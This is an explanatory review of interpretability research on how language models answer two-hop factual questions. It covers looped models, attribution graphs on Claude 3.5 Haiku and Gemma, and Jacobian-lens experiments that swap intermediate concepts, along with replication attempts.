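Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this with small models trained from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. Training also included 273,600 two-hop questions, but 5% of the facts never appeared in any of them. Each test question combined two facts from that 5%.

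A four-layer model failed completely when its layers ran once. The same design learned to answer these questions when the layers ran twice, and learned faster when they ran four times. An ordinary eight-layer model did as much computation as four layers run twice, but it also failed, so extra depth alone wasn't enough.

The failure looked much like the one in the invented model. In the eight-layer model, on the unused facts, the bridge became readable only at about layer 7, and the answer never became readable. In the looped model, activation patching showed that the first pass's hidden states at the first relation affected the final answer. The second pass could then use the same stored facts.

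Running the layers more times than in training also let some models answer longer questions. One model, trained with eight passes on questions of up to 16 hops, could answer questions of up to 24 hops when given more passes. But too many passes made the models less confident in the right answer and eventually lowered accuracy, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. They caution that their models are small and their inputs highly structured.

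Reusing layers removes the storage problem because a fact in any layer becomes available again on the next pass, but the model still has to learn to use it. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) notes that successes with reused layers came from training with frequent two-hop examples, about 6.8 per single fact in Kohli and colleagues' case, and that this training scored only the answers, whereas ordinary language-model training scores every token.

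*DiscoLoop* (2026) found that looped models can fail even when the bridge is available and the next pass should be able to retrieve the second fact. It investigates whether the bridge needs to look more like an input word for the next pass to use it well.

Larger looped models show some of the same benefits. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, a family of models that run their layers four times. With looping, models needed fewer examples to learn to combine facts, though they didn't memorise more individual facts.

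In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) tested two pretrained Ouro models on questions such as "What color is in Bob's box?", where the prompt states which box Bob has and what each box contains. Accuracy rose from 58% after the first pass to 94% after the third in the smaller model, and from 65% to 99.5% in the larger one. The models answered nearly all the one-hop versions correctly after a single pass, so the later passes helped mainly with combining facts.

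Mu and Wang then copied the attention queries at the final token, which determine which parts of the prompt that token attends to, from the third pass into the first. They chose the layers and passes in advance. Among questions that the model got wrong after one pass and right after three, the copied queries corrected 90% of answers in the smaller model and 97% in the larger. As a baseline, which back-patching lacks, they copied queries from a different question. These corrected 24% and 21%, about what chance would give with four possible colours.

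The facts were in the prompt, so this experiment doesn't test whether looping gives access to facts stored in different layers. The 90% figure also depends on ranking the four colours, because the smaller model didn't generate any colour after one pass. On more natural questions, the copied queries helped only the larger model, and helped it less than before.

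## Tracing Dallas to Texas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

When researchers study a two-hop question with patching or a probe, they have to decide in advance which intermediate fact to look for. With an attribution graph, they can trace back from the model's answer to whatever contributed to it, including things they didn't expect. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, but also took a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

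### A readable stand-in for the model

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons would be hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues instead trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's MLPs using units that are easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method in detail.

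The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features across all layers. Each one reads the hidden state at a single layer:

a_n = JumpReLU(E_n h_n)

Here h_n is the hidden state at layer n, E_n is a learned matrix, and a_n lists how active each feature is. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero, so most features are inactive at any given token. The active ones then combine to approximate the MLP's output:

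ŷ_n = D_1→n a_1 + D_2→n a_2 + … + D_n→n a_n

The D matrices are also learned. The sum includes features from every layer up to n, which is why the transcoder is called cross-layer. In a per-layer transcoder, each feature contributes only to its own layer's output.

Training reduces the difference between ŷ_n and the real MLP output, and penalizes using many features at once. The finished transcoder had an average of 235 active features per token and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it and the words it makes more likely.

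Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs produces a replacement model, which is often a rough copy of the original. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They left out the easiest tokens, so the two models would probably agree more often on ordinary text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using different prompts.

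To study one prompt, researchers correct the copy by adding back any difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's as an error node. They also record the model's attention patterns, meaning how much each token attends to the others, and hold them fixed. The resulting local replacement model matches Haiku's activity and output exactly on that prompt. It may not match on other prompts, because the errors and attention patterns would differ. Even on the original prompt, it might produce the same output by a different mechanism.

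### Computing and simplifying the graph

The nodes of an attribution graph are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely outputs. An edge from a source feature s to a target t has this strength:

edge(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

The first term is the source's activation. The second is how much one unit of this activation affects the target through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. The calculation extends one from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024).

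Because researchers hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 4 (the numbers here are invented). A Texas feature with an activation of 6 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 3. If a "say a capital" feature contributes 2 and a Dallas feature contributes 1, the total is 6, and "say Austin" is active. Without the Texas feature, the total falls to 3, and "say Austin" switches off.

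Removing the Dallas feature would directly subtract only 1, but the total could fall by as much as 4 if the Texas feature depends on it. An edge shows only the direct effect, so researchers have to follow longer paths to find the indirect effects.

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If N is the resulting matrix, the influence of one node on another over paths of every length is:

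B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

N covers direct effects, N² covers paths with two edges, and so on. Researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and leaves one edge in 500.

A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, so researchers group related features by hand into supernodes. For example, one of Haiku's Texas features is active on text about Texas law and government. The legal part of its meaning isn't relevant to the Dallas prompt, so researchers can group it with other Texas features.

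This grouping is subjective, but Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results. Ameisen and colleagues tried grouping features automatically but found no method that worked well enough. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) try to automate more of this work. The second uses 15 human-annotated graphs as references.

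### Two routes to Austin

The simplified graph for the Dallas prompt contains these connections:

- Dallas features promote Texas features.
- Features for the word "capital" promote "say a capital" features.
- The Texas and "say a capital" features both promote "say Austin" features. They also make the output "Austin" more likely directly.
- Dallas features also have direct positive connections to Austin features, without going through Texas.

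The first three connections amount to two-hop reasoning, with Texas as the bridge, and the last is a shortcut. On this prompt, Haiku appears to have both combined two facts and relied on a direct association, though researchers often ask which of the two a model did. Lindsey and colleagues compare this to a coherent feedforward loop, a common pattern in biological systems in which one element promotes another both directly and through an intermediate.

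They found parallel routes on almost every prompt they studied, including the one about Michael Jordan's sport.

One late feature in the Dallas graph is active when "Austin" is the likely next word, but makes that word less likely. Lindsey and colleagues often saw such features in late layers and suspect, but aren't sure, that these features regulate the model's confidence.

### Inhibiting one group at a time

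The graph describes the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on Haiku itself. They inhibited each group of features by setting the features' activations to a negative multiple of their original values.

When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features became less active, while the "say a capital" features barely changed. Haiku then named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the features for "capital" made the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features less active, but the Texas features stayed about the same. When the researchers inhibited the "say a capital" features, Haiku completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

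These results suggest that Haiku represents the place and the type of answer separately. They are weaker evidence that it relies on the intermediate step, Texas, because inhibiting the representation of Dallas should weaken both the direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin and the two-hop route through Texas. Weakening either one could explain the loss of "Austin".

The size of the interventions is also a reason for caution. Ameisen and colleagues say that setting features to zero often doesn't change the output meaningfully. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so they have to overcompensate for the rest. That is plausible, but a strong intervention can also push the model into an unnatural state.

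### Swapping Texas for California

In a more specific test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with another state. They first made a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". It had the same structure, with California features replacing the Texas ones and "say Sacramento" replacing "say Austin". When they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

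The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so the shortcut should still have favoured Austin, but the new state determined the answer. This is good evidence that later parts of the model use its representation of the state to find the capital. The swap doesn't show how much each route contributes without an intervention. The two-hop route might normally provide most of the support for the answer, or it might reinforce an answer that the shortcut would have produced anyway.

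The researchers also changed the answer by injecting features for places that aren't US states, but these swaps needed stronger injections. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the mechanism active on the original prompt, which asks about a state. If so, the second hop isn't a completely general procedure for finding capitals. The transcoder may also have captured those places less completely, which would make stronger injections necessary too.

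### Which effects count as evidence

The method guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the researchers choose an intervention layer and calculate the MLP outputs up to that layer using the altered features. They hold the outputs at those values and let the model compute the rest. This technique, called constrained patching, prevents knock-on effects before the intervention layer.

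Up to that layer, the intervention's direct effects must match the graph because both come from the same transcoder weights. If the graph has an edge from Dallas to Texas, and the Texas features read from a layer within this range, inhibiting the Dallas features will make the Texas features less active regardless of how Haiku normally works. The useful test is whether features after the intervention layer, and the final answer, also change as the graph predicts.

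Interventions on Haiku might not have the effects the graph predicts, for two reasons. A mechanism missing from the graph could overwhelm the predicted effect. Or the graph could show a chain of effects that doesn't exist in Haiku, which Lindsey and colleagues call mechanistic unfaithfulness. For example, the replacement model might go from Dallas to Texas to "say Austin" while Haiku reaches the same answer some other way. Exact agreement on the unaltered prompt can't rule this out, because the error nodes force the two models to agree there.

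Ameisen and colleagues tested how well their graphs predict the effects of interventions. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and found a correlation of 0.72 between the change in later features and the influence shown in the graph. They also made the same changes to the 18-layer model and its local replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The gap grew in later layers, so longer chains are less reliable than single links.

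The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is stronger evidence than a change in a feature's activity, because Haiku's own later layers produced the answer and nobody has to interpret a feature to understand it. The prediction was also very specific. The evidence is somewhat weaker because Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several intervention layers and used the one with the largest effect. Other experiments that swap the intermediate concept find it differently.

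### Is the shortcut real?

On two-hop questions, a cross-layer transcoder can skip steps that the original model takes, because its features can write directly to much later layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with per-layer transcoders had a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at layer 1. It also did not show an interaction in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other.

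Ameisen and colleagues see this as a trade-off. Shorter paths are easier to read, and a single feature missed by the transcoder is less likely to break a chain. But the graph may no longer match the model's causal structure.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong post, demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose true computation is known. A cross-layer transcoder can rewrite a multi-hop computation as a sum of single-hop ones and still match the model's behaviour. The usual penalty for using many features can encourage this, since leaving out intermediate steps means fewer active features. The post also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where the two types of transcoder sometimes imply very different circuits.

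For the Dallas prompt, this bias casts more doubt on the shortcut than on the two-hop route. A method that tends to leave out intermediate steps could create a false link from Dallas to Austin, but it would be less likely to produce a false Texas step. The swap to California is also independent evidence for the Texas step. The shortcut is plausible, since Dallas and Austin often appear together in text, but an edge in the graph is weaker evidence than an intervention. A useful test would be to remove the Texas features without adding another state and measure how often Haiku still answers "Austin."

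### Replications on open models

Anthropic hasn't released Haiku's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the original experiment. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that makes attribution graphs for open models of up to 14 billion parameters, and used it to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google.

The researchers found Texas features on the Dallas prompt and California features on the Oakland one. The published graph groups six Texas features at the token "Dallas", in layers 4 to 20 of the model's 26. "Dallas" is the last token of the phrase "the state containing Dallas", and earlier work on two-hop questions also found the intermediate answer at the last token of such phrases.

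For the swap, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. They applied the changes in layers 16 to 21. The table shows Gemma's most likely next tokens.

| Before the swap | Probability | After the swap | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austin | 44.1% | Sacramento | 30.3% |
| not | 7.7% | San | 11.2% |
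| the | 5.3% | Austin | 8.7% |
| Texas | 4.1% | not | 7.7% |
| Fort | 3.6% | the | 4.1% |

The swap worked, but less cleanly than the top answer alone suggests. "San" is probably the start of a Californian city's name, such as San Francisco, just as "Fort" is probably the start of Fort Worth. The California features may therefore promote places in California generally, while other features favour the capital among them. The model would still be combining two facts, but this is less like looking up a single answer. The 8.7% for "Austin" might come from the shortcut or from Texas not being fully removed.

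Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, report a similar result for Gemma. On the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Texas features activated first, followed by "say Austin" features. They also found direct paths from Dallas to Austin. Gemma is a much weaker model than Haiku, so the combination of routes isn't unique to Haiku. But the question was nearly the same, and the researchers used the same family of tools.

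Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the joint report, lets anyone make graphs for Gemma without writing code, and users had made more than 7,000 by the time of the report. Other researchers have adapted the method to new problems. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses edited facts, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome instead of Paris, to find where knowledge appears in Gemma's graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a version of Gemma that accepts images.

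### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues chose the Dallas prompt from the roughly one quarter of prompts where their method worked well, so the experiment can't show how often Haiku reasons in two hops. On the other prompts, the model may have taken steps that the transcoder missed, or it may not have used readable intermediate steps.

Error nodes are one cause of failure. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled capitals and misspelled words, almost every node on those words was an error node, so they couldn't trace how the model had identified the request as one to refuse. Better transcoders reduce the problem only gradually. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures how much of the influence on the output researchers can trace back through features to the input tokens, rather than to errors. Its new design, which shares a fixed number of active features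 across all the layers, reached 62%, compared with 58% for a version that has the same total but selects features separately in each layer.

A graph also describes only one run of the model. The joint report compares it to an execution trace, a record of what a program did with one input. The Dallas graph can show how Haiku reached Austin, but not how it stores facts about capitals in general. The features may also divide the computation unnaturally. For example, other research suggests that language models add numbers using a helix-like representation, whereas attribution graphs show many separate features for particular combinations of numbers.

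A larger gap is that the Dallas graph doesn't explain attention. It can show that information about Texas reached the final token, but not why that token attended to the position the information came from. On some prompts, this is the main thing a researcher wants to know. For example, Haiku completes a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II with "B", the letter next to 1945. The original graph showed that Haiku copied the "B" from that option, but not how it selected the right option.

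Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to address this. An attention head scores how relevant one token is to another by comparing their hidden states. If features make up those hidden states, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W v_j) + other terms

Here i is a feature at the attending token and j is a feature at the token it might attend to. Their activations are a_i and a_j, their vectors are v_i and v_j, and W contains the head's learned weights. The other terms cover biases and reconstruction errors. Researchers can list the feature pairs that raised the score most.

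In the multiple-choice example, the important heads attended to "correct answer" features on the 1945 option. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed those features and added them to another option, Haiku's answer changed accordingly. They still couldn't fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid some of the inputs.

To identify which attention heads carry each edge, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer. This makes the effects through the MLPs nonlinear, so the edges may apply only to the particular prompt. Their examples don't include the Dallas question.

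One of them does show a model skipping an intermediate step that researchers expected. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that Haiku, when asked whether a banana is yellow, recalled the fruit's colour and compared it with the one in the question. Instead, some attention heads responded when the stated colour matched "banana", and others responded when it didn't. When the researchers replaced "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads, Haiku's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

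## Swapping the intermediate concept: the Jacobian lens experiments

Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they tested only one question and needed a transcoder with 30 million features. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, introduces a way to make such swaps with less computation, and it reports results from dozens of two-hop questions. The method, called the Jacobian lens (J-lens), assigns each token in a model's vocabulary a direction in the hidden state. Researchers can use these directions to read a bridge entity or to replace it.

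The title alludes to a theory of human consciousness. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) discuss how far the comparison holds. The same collection contains a review by Nanda, who worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to try to reproduce the experiments on an open model.

### How the lens works

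Changing a hidden state in the middle of a model during a forward pass affects the final-layer hidden states at that token and at later ones. If the change is small enough, its effects are proportional to its size, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe them. Each entry gives the effect of one number in the middle state on one number in a final state.

The J-lens averages these matrices:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

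Here h_ℓ,t is the hidden state at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final-layer state at the same token or a later one. E is the average over pairs of tokens and over 1,000 samples of text, each 128 tokens long. This gives one matrix per layer, which researchers compute once and can then use on any prompt. They read a hidden state h from layer ℓ with:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

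W_U and norm are the output matrix and final normalisation step, as in the logit lens. The result ranks tokens by how strongly h disposes the model to output them, either immediately or later.

Averaging matters because a concept's effect on the output depends on the prompt. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening a representation of a spider should make "8" more likely, because later layers use the animal to work out the number of legs. In a text about venom, the same change would favour other words. A Jacobian from one prompt would mix these specific effects with the representation's general tendency to make the model say "spider". Averaging over many contexts largely cancels the specific effects and leaves the general tendency.

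### Why other lenses miss the bridge

The logit lens is equivalent to the Jacobian lens without J_ℓ, as if middle layers encoded words the same way the last layer does. The tuned lens trains a map for each layer to predict the model's final output, so it is good at anticipating the answer but bad at showing the steps before it.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on a prompt with "Mars" as the bridge and "red" as the answer. From lower to higher layers, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but before about 58% of the model's depth it returns fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% onwards, with "Mars" ranked lower in some of its readouts.

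On two-hop prompts in general, the J-lens was only modestly better than the logit lens at finding the bridge. Its advantage was clearer in interventions, where removing the J-lens direction for the bridge changed the model's predictions about twice as much as removing the equivalent direction from either of the other lenses.

Nanda uses basketball as an example to explain the tuned lens's weakness. A map trained to predict the final layer learns whatever the model usually computes after representing basketball, so its output includes those later results too. The Jacobian measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to set off that further processing. Nanda attributes most of the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens to its also covering later tokens. A model that has just read "Michael Jordan" is unlikely to output "basketball" as the next word, but it may well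 do so soon after.

### The J-space

A vocabulary contains more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions, so a combination of enough J-lens vectors can reproduce practically any hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many vectors they combine. They define the J-space as the set of points of this form:

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, where every a is zero or more

Each v is the J-lens vector for one token, and k is usually at most 25. The J-space component of a hidden state is the nearest point in J-space, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting that component. In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at above-chance levels. Together they accounted for less than 10% of the variance in the hidden states.

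The readouts are informative only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. In the last few layers they mostly show the next token, and in the first third they are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack such representations or the lens fails to read them.

The second possibility is a concern for two-hop research. In the six models Biran and colleagues studied, the bridge first became readable, on average, between 14% and 34% of the way through the model. The J-lens experiments used different models, but the J-lens could be missing the bridge when it first appears.

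### Exchanging two concepts

To replace a source concept s with a target concept t, researchers put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V = [v_s v_t] and calculate:

c = V†h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V† is the pseudoinverse of V. Applying it to h gives c, the amounts of the two vectors that best account for h. The function σ swaps these amounts.

Consider an invented hidden state with only two dimensions, h = (3.6, 0.8). Let the vector for "spider" be (1, 0) and the vector for "ant" be (0.6, 0.8). The state contains 3 units of spider and 1 unit of ant:

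3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 0.8)

The swap changes this to 1 unit of spider and 3 units of ant:

1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 2.4)

The method has to solve for both amounts together because the vectors overlap. Projecting h onto the ant vector alone would give 2.8 units of ant, most of it due to h's spider component. A real hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and the swap leaves everything perpendicular to the two vectors unchanged.

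The formula also implies that a swap does little if the model represents the source concept only weakly. If the toy state contained 1 unit of each animal, exchanging the amounts would change nothing.

A standard swap is gentler than Hanna and colleagues' swap of Texas for California in Gemma because it only exchanges amounts already present in the state. Like other patches, it can still produce an unnatural result.

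### From eight legs to six

On the web-spinning prompt, the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers swapped it for "ant" at every token, the model changed its answer from 8 legs to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues then tried 50 two-hop prompts with known bridges. They picked each replacement at random from the same category as the original bridge, and counted a swap as successful only if the answer matching the replacement became the model's most likely output. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models they tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

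These are strong results for such a demanding test. The researchers picked the replacements at random, so they could not choose only swaps they expected to work. However, a swap is more likely to succeed by chance on questions with few plausible answers, such as those about leg counts.

A failed swap doesn't show that the model skipped the bridge. The model might have represented the bridge in a form that the J-lens vector captured poorly, or a shortcut from the prompt to the answer might have outweighed the swap.

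Gurnee and colleagues cite a similar, earlier experiment by Li and colleagues, who used the logit lens to find the intermediate concept in the middle layers and then changed the model's answer by patching along the directions the lens identified.

### Ruling out a hidden answer

Swapping spider for ant could change the answer from 8 to 6 without the model doing a second hop. The spider vector might contain a little of the vector for "8", and the ant vector a little of the one for "6", so exchanging the animals would also exchange the answers.

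To test whether the bridge swap worked only by exchanging answers, Gurnee and colleagues compared it with a swap of the answer itself, applying each over different ranges of layers. If it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

Nanda considers a subtler alternative, using the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might get a general sense of Frenchness from "champagne" and, in parallel, work out that the answer should be a capital city. It could then combine the two to get Paris, without first identifying France and then looking up its capital. Even then, replacing France would change the answer, because it would replace the Frenchness.

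If that were the whole explanation, replacing Paris should work about as well as replacing France in the same layers. In Claude's middle layers, replacing the bridge worked much better, so Nanda thinks the alternative is unlikely there. The timing is good evidence that the second hop is a separate step in a typical successful trial. But the timing is a median, so Claude may still answer some questions in the parallel way.

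### The small part of the state that redirects the answer

The swaps show that J-lens vectors can change the answer, but other representations of the bridge might do so equally well. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by computing a vector for each bridge without the J-lens. For a bridge such as China, they averaged the hidden states from prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the bridges. The resulting vector, which they call a probe, represents what the China prompts share.

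The researchers split each probe into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. They then used different parts of the probes to swap one intermediate concept for another on 90 two-hop prompts.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials that gave the predicted answer |
| --- | --- |
| The J-lens vectors for the two bridges | 60% |
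| The J-space component of the probes | 61% |
| The remainder of the probes | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The last row shows a test for an indirect effect. Swapping the remainder might cause later layers to write the new country into the J-space, which would then change the answer. To block this, Gurnee and colleagues held the bridge's J-space coordinates at their values from an ordinary run. Success fell from 28% to 6%, which suggests that most of the remainder's effect had come through the J-space.

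However, holding those coordinates fixed both blocks a route and keeps the original country in the J-space at full strength, so the model receives conflicting information. The 6% therefore reflects which part of the state usually prevails in a conflict, and the remainder might have more influence if the J-space were neutral. But swapping the J-space component succeeded 61% of the time, even though it also creates a conflict, at least initially, because the remainder still represents the original country.

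The result is also a reason to be cautious about probes, because a probe could identify China very accurately from the other 85% to 90% of the variance, which had much less effect on the answer.

### One concept, many questions

A general representation of the bridge should work for many different questions, and one swap did change all four of Claude's answers about France to answers about China. Gurnee and colleagues extended the test to countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each, or 16 in total. They used four concepts per category, which gave 12 possible swaps per question and 192 trials.

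The swap produced the predicted answer in 76 trials, or 40%. When they doubled the amounts they subtracted and added, this rose to 101, or 53%. The results varied enormously between categories:

| Category | Successes at normal strength |
| --- | --- |
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals together | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |

Months accounted for most of the successful swaps in the months and animals categories combined. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave its original answer, but the answer expected from the swap often moved up the ranking. Failures were concentrated among concepts whose J-lens vectors were only weakly present before the swap, as expected from the swap formula.

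The France example is typical of countries but not of concepts in general. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a form that doesn't match the vectors for words such as "three". Either would be a problem for studying two-hop questions with numbers as bridges, such as Greenblatt's question about Tesla's age.

These 192 trials also have a limitation as evidence about bridges, because the prompts named the concept. "The capital of France is" needs only one hop. Another experiment comes closer to a true two-hop question. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish that never mentioned the language's name, and then answered questions that depended on it. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of each question:

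- Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo.
- Asked for the word for "hello", it changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour".
- Asked for the currency used before the euro, it changed from the peseta to the franc.

Across eight passages, the answers to such questions changed on essentially every trial. The language is an unstated intermediate step between the passage and the answer, and the same replacement works for several second hops.

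The same swap didn't affect the model's ability to continue the passage in Spanish. The model must therefore be able to use information about the language without relying on the J-lens vector for "Spanish". Yet "Spanish" was about as visible in the J-lens readouts when the model was continuing the passage as when it was answering questions.

The model's weights suggest how one representation can be used to answer so many questions. In the middle layers, the MLPs amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and some attention heads are unusually good at copying these vectors between tokens. Both properties would make a bridge available to many later computations. The evidence is only indirect, however, because Gurnee and colleagues measured the amplification by feeding single vectors to the MLPs, which normally receive many kinds of information at once.

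### Removing the J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time. Gurnee and colleagues also removed much of the J-space at once by deleting the hidden state's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid simply deleting the answer. They repeated this over light, medium and heavy ranges of layers.

Sonnet 4.5 normally answered nearly all of the 50 two-hop prompts correctly, but its accuracy fell almost to zero with the heavy version of the removal. On ordinary text, the removal usually changed the model's predictions much less. Where it did matter, the prediction often depended on something the text implied. In one case, the next word depended on the nationality of the botanist a species was named after, which is close to a naturally occurring two-hop question.

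Even under the heavy version, the model still did about as well as usual at classifying sentiment, finding answers in a passage (a test called SQuAD) and answering multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU). Anthropic's summary of the research also lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space.

That description is too broad. On TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering answer choices, Sonnet 4.5's score fell well below that of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. SQuAD includes the answer in the passage and MMLU lists it among the choices, so neither shows that the model can still produce a fact from memory. Some trivia questions may also need an intermediate concept, because they describe a person or place instead of naming it, and this could explain part of the drop. A cleaner test would apply the same removal to each hop separately, using prompts such as "The number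 of legs on a spider is".

A smaller experiment separates identifying a concept from using it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They then asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. To avoid France reliably, the model has to identify it and then use that information to choose another country.

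Across 63 such items, removing the implied concept's J-lens vector in the earlier middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept, but made it about five times as likely to name the concept when told not to. Removing the vector for another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. This supports the idea that models especially need these representations when a further step depends on them.

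The damage was much smaller when the model solved maths word problems with a chain of thought than when it answered them immediately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps partly substitute for the J-space.

### Bridges with longer names

The J-lens has one vector per token, but many bridges have names that span several tokens. For Tchaikovsky, it has a vector for "tch", which could also begin other words. Its success at both reading and swapping fell sharply as bridge names got longer. The 50-prompt test used only single-token bridges, so the 70% success rate applies to the bridges the method handles best.

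Gurnee and colleagues developed a variant, the template lens, for longer names. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write short passages that would naturally continue with that word. They averaged the hidden states just before the word would appear, then adjusted the result to isolate what distinguished that word from the others.

With these vectors, they swapped Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. The answer changed from "Russian" to "German", and the reverse swap worked too. They tested readouts on 126 prompts and swaps on 112 pairs of concepts. The template lens did about equally well regardless of the length of the name. Its main weakness is that it tends to show the answer too early, much as the tuned lens does, which makes it less reliable for establishing the order of the two hops.

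Neither lens shows how concepts relate to one another. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" lists three concepts without indicating that the legs belong to the spider. Nanda similarly describes the J-lens as a tool that finds a model's variables but reveals little about how the model computes them. In the spider example, the experiments identify a representation that the second hop uses, but not the components that derived "spider" from the description or those that turned it into a number. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

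### Reproducing the swaps on an open model

The main results come from Anthropic's experiments on its own closed models, so outsiders can't repeat them directly. But Anthropic released its code and prompts, and Neuronpedia hosts a version of the lens for open models. Nanda, who works for a competitor, received an advance draft and tested the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a J-lens computed from 25 text samples.

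He considers the paper's core claims replicated, and finds overwhelming evidence that models store intermediate variables in a shared space. His results on two-hop questions are much less clear. Swapping the bridge at first seemed to have a weak effect in the right direction. On closer examination, swapping the answer always worked better, so these tests didn't reproduce the pattern that had ruled out a hidden answer in Claude. Swaps involving other languages replicated, but those involving poetry and arithmetic didn't, possibly because his team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

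Nanda attributes the two-hop result to the questions being too easy. His team could use only questions that Qwen answered correctly without writing out its reasoning, and these included closely related pairs such as France and Paris. Qwen may have answered them by combining Frenchness with the idea of a capital city.

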